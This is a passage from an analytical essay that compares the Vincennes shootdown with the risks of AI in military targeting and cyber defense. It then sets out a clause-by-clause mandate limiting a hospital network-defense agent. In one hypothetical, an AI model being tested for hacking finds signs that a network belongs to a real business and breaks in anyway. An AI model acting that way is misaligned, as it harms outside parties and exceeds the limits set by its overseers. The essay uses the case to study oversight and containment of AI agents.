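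The damage can also occur in many places at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The software had not misjudged a threat, but the case shows how quickly one fault can spread through a defensive system that many organizations use.

Admiral Less had time to answer a request from Vincennes, even though his answer was of little use. An AI system may act within a fraction of a second, so that a superior can only review what it has already done. *Army of None* describes how new software at the trading firm Knight Capital made more than a thousand trades a second in 2012, losing money on each. Nobody could stop it, and the firm was ruined within 45 minutes.

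However, a fast agent can also check more. The adviser would have needed about ten seconds to read the altitude twice, while a computer can compare every reading from the whole flight almost instantly. Speed does not help with checks that depend on other people or on events, because a pilot takes just as long to answer the radio and an aircraft just as long to turn. A mandate can therefore require far more checks of existing data than Rogers could have managed, but it must still leave time for the pilot or aircraft to respond.

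Software can also keep better records than a ship's crew. An organization can log all the data an AI agent received and every action it took or declined to take, then run the same cases again after changing the agent's instructions.

### Evidence from 2026

The American war with Iran has provided new cases, mostly of software that advises people. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from the Maven Smart System. The total reached 13,000 after a month. Maven identifies possible targets in satellite images and other intelligence, and planners have used Claude with it to sort the information and set priorities.

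A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, compared with the nearly four minutes Rogers had for a single aircraft. The comparison overstates the haste, because many officers work at once and planners can choose targets well before a war starts, but it still gives a reason to ask how carefully anyone examined each target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in March that AI tools help leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Arms Control Today's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over such decisions. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* goes further, arguing from Israel's use of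 AI targeting that people with the final say tend to defer to the algorithm.

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology and former Navy intelligence officer, thinks this worry is older than modern AI. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, he lists the shootdown of Flight 655 among earlier examples of automation bias, the tendency to give too much weight to a computer's output. It is an odd example, because the crew of Vincennes gave their computer's output too little weight. Carlson's decision to defer to Vincennes is a better one, since he did so partly because the ship had Aegis. Lindsay argues more convincingly that organizations determine how well such systems work, and that Israel's lax rules of engagement probably explain more civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias does. The default label in the Gulf was similarly a human choice that the equipment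 did not require.

The worst known targeting error of the Iran war may not have involved AI. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base and had been inside its perimeter until a wall was built between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes a report that the school was on an American target list, but as of March there was no confirmation that AI had helped select it. An outdated entry on a list could have caused the strike without any AI, in which case a faster system using the same list would have passed the error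 along sooner.

AI's role is clearer in an episode that CNN reported in September, recounted in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) dates the episode to the spring.

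CNN relied on four unnamed people and could not establish what the ship was carrying. If their account is right, the report's familiar format made an uncertain claim look official and hid its source, much as the F-14 tag on the large screen did in 1988. The chatbot had no authority to act, but its mistake still nearly led to the use of force. Directive 3000.09 would not have helped, because it governs weapons, not the software analysts use to write reports. A person caught the mistake, apparently because they had time to check the original evidence instead of rereading the report.

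That chatbot could only advise, but a system that acts on its own could turn a false belief directly into harm. Suppose a company tests how well an AI model can break into computers and tells it that everything it can reach is a simulation, but a technician has mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet. The model finds signs that one network belongs to a real business but breaks in anyway.

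The comparison with the Vincennes is the author's own. In both cases an agent starts with a false belief that people above it have encouraged, has evidence against it, and acts on the belief anyway. An error like the model's could happen without a gun battle or a fear of dying, so taking frightened humans out of a decision would not necessarily prevent it. The resemblance is limited because the model is not judging a threat or deciding under a deadline whether to fire a missile, and similar behavior in people and software may have quite different causes.

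Fogarty's standard, which cleared Rogers based on what people had told him, would excuse the model because its testers misled it. The standard the Navy applied to the captain of Gettysburg would also take into account the evidence the model could have heeded. The stricter standard is better for software because developers can use the finding to change later models without punishing anyone.

### A mandate for a network-defense agent

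Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyberspace capabilities either, and a civilian organization would in any case have to write its own rules for software that defends its network. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to watch for intruders, and at 2 a.m. an administrator's account starts copying patient records to an unfamiliar server. A criminal may be about to lock the records and demand a ransom, or a contractor may be running a backup later than planned. The hospital could lose its records if the agent waits, but doctors could lose access to test results during treatment if it shuts down the wrong machine.

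The figures below are invented to illustrate the tradeoff. The agent raises 1,000 serious alerts a year, of which 100 are real intrusions. With no limits on its authority, it would shut down every machine that triggered an alert, stopping all 100 intrusions but interrupting harmless work 900 times. Each clause of the mandate reduces those interruptions or makes them less harmful, but lets some intrusions succeed.

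*Evidence. The agent may restrict an account or machine only if two signs of intrusion come from separate sources.*

Login records and a network traffic monitor would count as separate sources, but two alarms based on the same login record would not. This rule would have helped on the Vincennes, where several people repeated an identification that may have come from one stray reply. If four real intrusions each produce only one sign, the agent misses them, but it interrupts harmless activity 150 times instead of 900.

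*Default label. The agent calls unusual activity "unexplained" and records the source of any other label. It may not treat activity as hostile because of where it began or because nobody answered a query.*

Criminals may have broken in through a contractor's network before. If the agent still does not count a connection from that network as one of the two signs, it misses two more intrusions, but harmless interruptions fall to 90. That leaves 94 real intrusions and 90 harmless cases, so each case has about an even chance of being real.

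*Reversible steps first. The agent begins by suspending the account and blocking the machine's connections for ten minutes.*

A 50% chance of an intrusion is enough to justify a short block, but not a shutdown that might interrupt treatment. Some intruders will already have a program running on the blocked machine, and that program can keep destroying files there. Suppose the block therefore fails to stop two intrusions that an immediate shutdown would have stopped.

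*Independent check. During the block, a separate system with its own data reports what the account is doing and whether scheduled work explains it. The agent does not say what it suspects.*

A technician or another company's software could do this, but a second copy of the agent could not. The questions are about facts, whereas the request that Vincennes sent to Less was for agreement. If the check clears 81 of the 90 harmless cases and wrongly clears three real intrusions, 89 intrusions and nine harmless cases remain, so the agent is right in about 91 percent of the remaining cases.

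The order of the check and the block matters. If intruders need an hour on average to do serious harm, and are equally likely to succeed in any minute, a two-minute check before the block would let about three more in every hundred succeed. Checking after the block is in place adds little delay.

*Forbidden alone. Without staff approval, the agent may never shut down a section of the network, block more than five machines at once, delete data, enter computers outside the hospital, or change its own mandate or logs.*

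The limit of five machines guards against shared faults. If a bad update makes ordinary backups look like intrusions everywhere, the agent must ask a person before blocking the whole hospital. Suppose ten of the 89 confirmed intrusions have spread so far that only shutting down a section would stop them. Staff respond to eight of the ten requests after 20 minutes, and by then about two of those intruders have done their damage.

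*No answer. If nobody responds, the agent calls the next person on its list and renews the block only while fresh checks confirm the threat. Silence is neither approval nor evidence.*

The other two requests go unanswered, and both intrusions succeed. The hospital could avoid some of this loss by paying someone to be on call at night, which may be cheaper than giving the agent more authority.

| Clause | Intrusions that succeed because of it | Harmless cases interrupted |
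|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0 | 900 |
| Evidence | 4 | 150 |
| Default label | 2 | 90 |
| Reversible steps first | 2 | 90, at first for ten minutes |
| Independent check | 3 | 81 briefly, 9 for longer |
| Forbidden alone | 2 | No change, but no large shutdown without approval |
| No answer | 2 | No change |
| Whole mandate | 15 | 81 briefly, 9 for longer |

Fifteen successful intrusions a year is a lot for a hospital to accept, and some clauses do more good than others for each intrusion they allow. The evidence clause prevents about 188 wrongful interruptions per intrusion, while the default label prevents only 30. If the hospital considers one successful intrusion as bad as 100 wrongful interruptions, it should keep the evidence clause and let the agent count the contractor's network as a sign. The contractor's staff would then suffer most of the mistakes, as travelers from Bandar Abbas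 did under the label in the Gulf.

Faster attackers would raise the mandate's total cost. If intruders using AI needed two minutes on average instead of an hour, the agent could still block a machine within a second, but staff who took 20 minutes to respond would almost always be too late. All ten widespread intrusions would succeed, instead of four, and the total would rise to 21. The hospital would then have a strong reason to let the agent shut down sections of the network by itself.

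The hospital's managers could authorize the agent in advance to shut down billing and scheduling without approval, since doctors can work without them for an hour, but require a person to approve any shutdown that affects patient care. This would help only with intrusions that a billing or scheduling shutdown can contain. The hospital could test each version of the mandate before choosing by replaying a year of past alerts, including those on which the agent took no action, and replacing the invented figures with its own.
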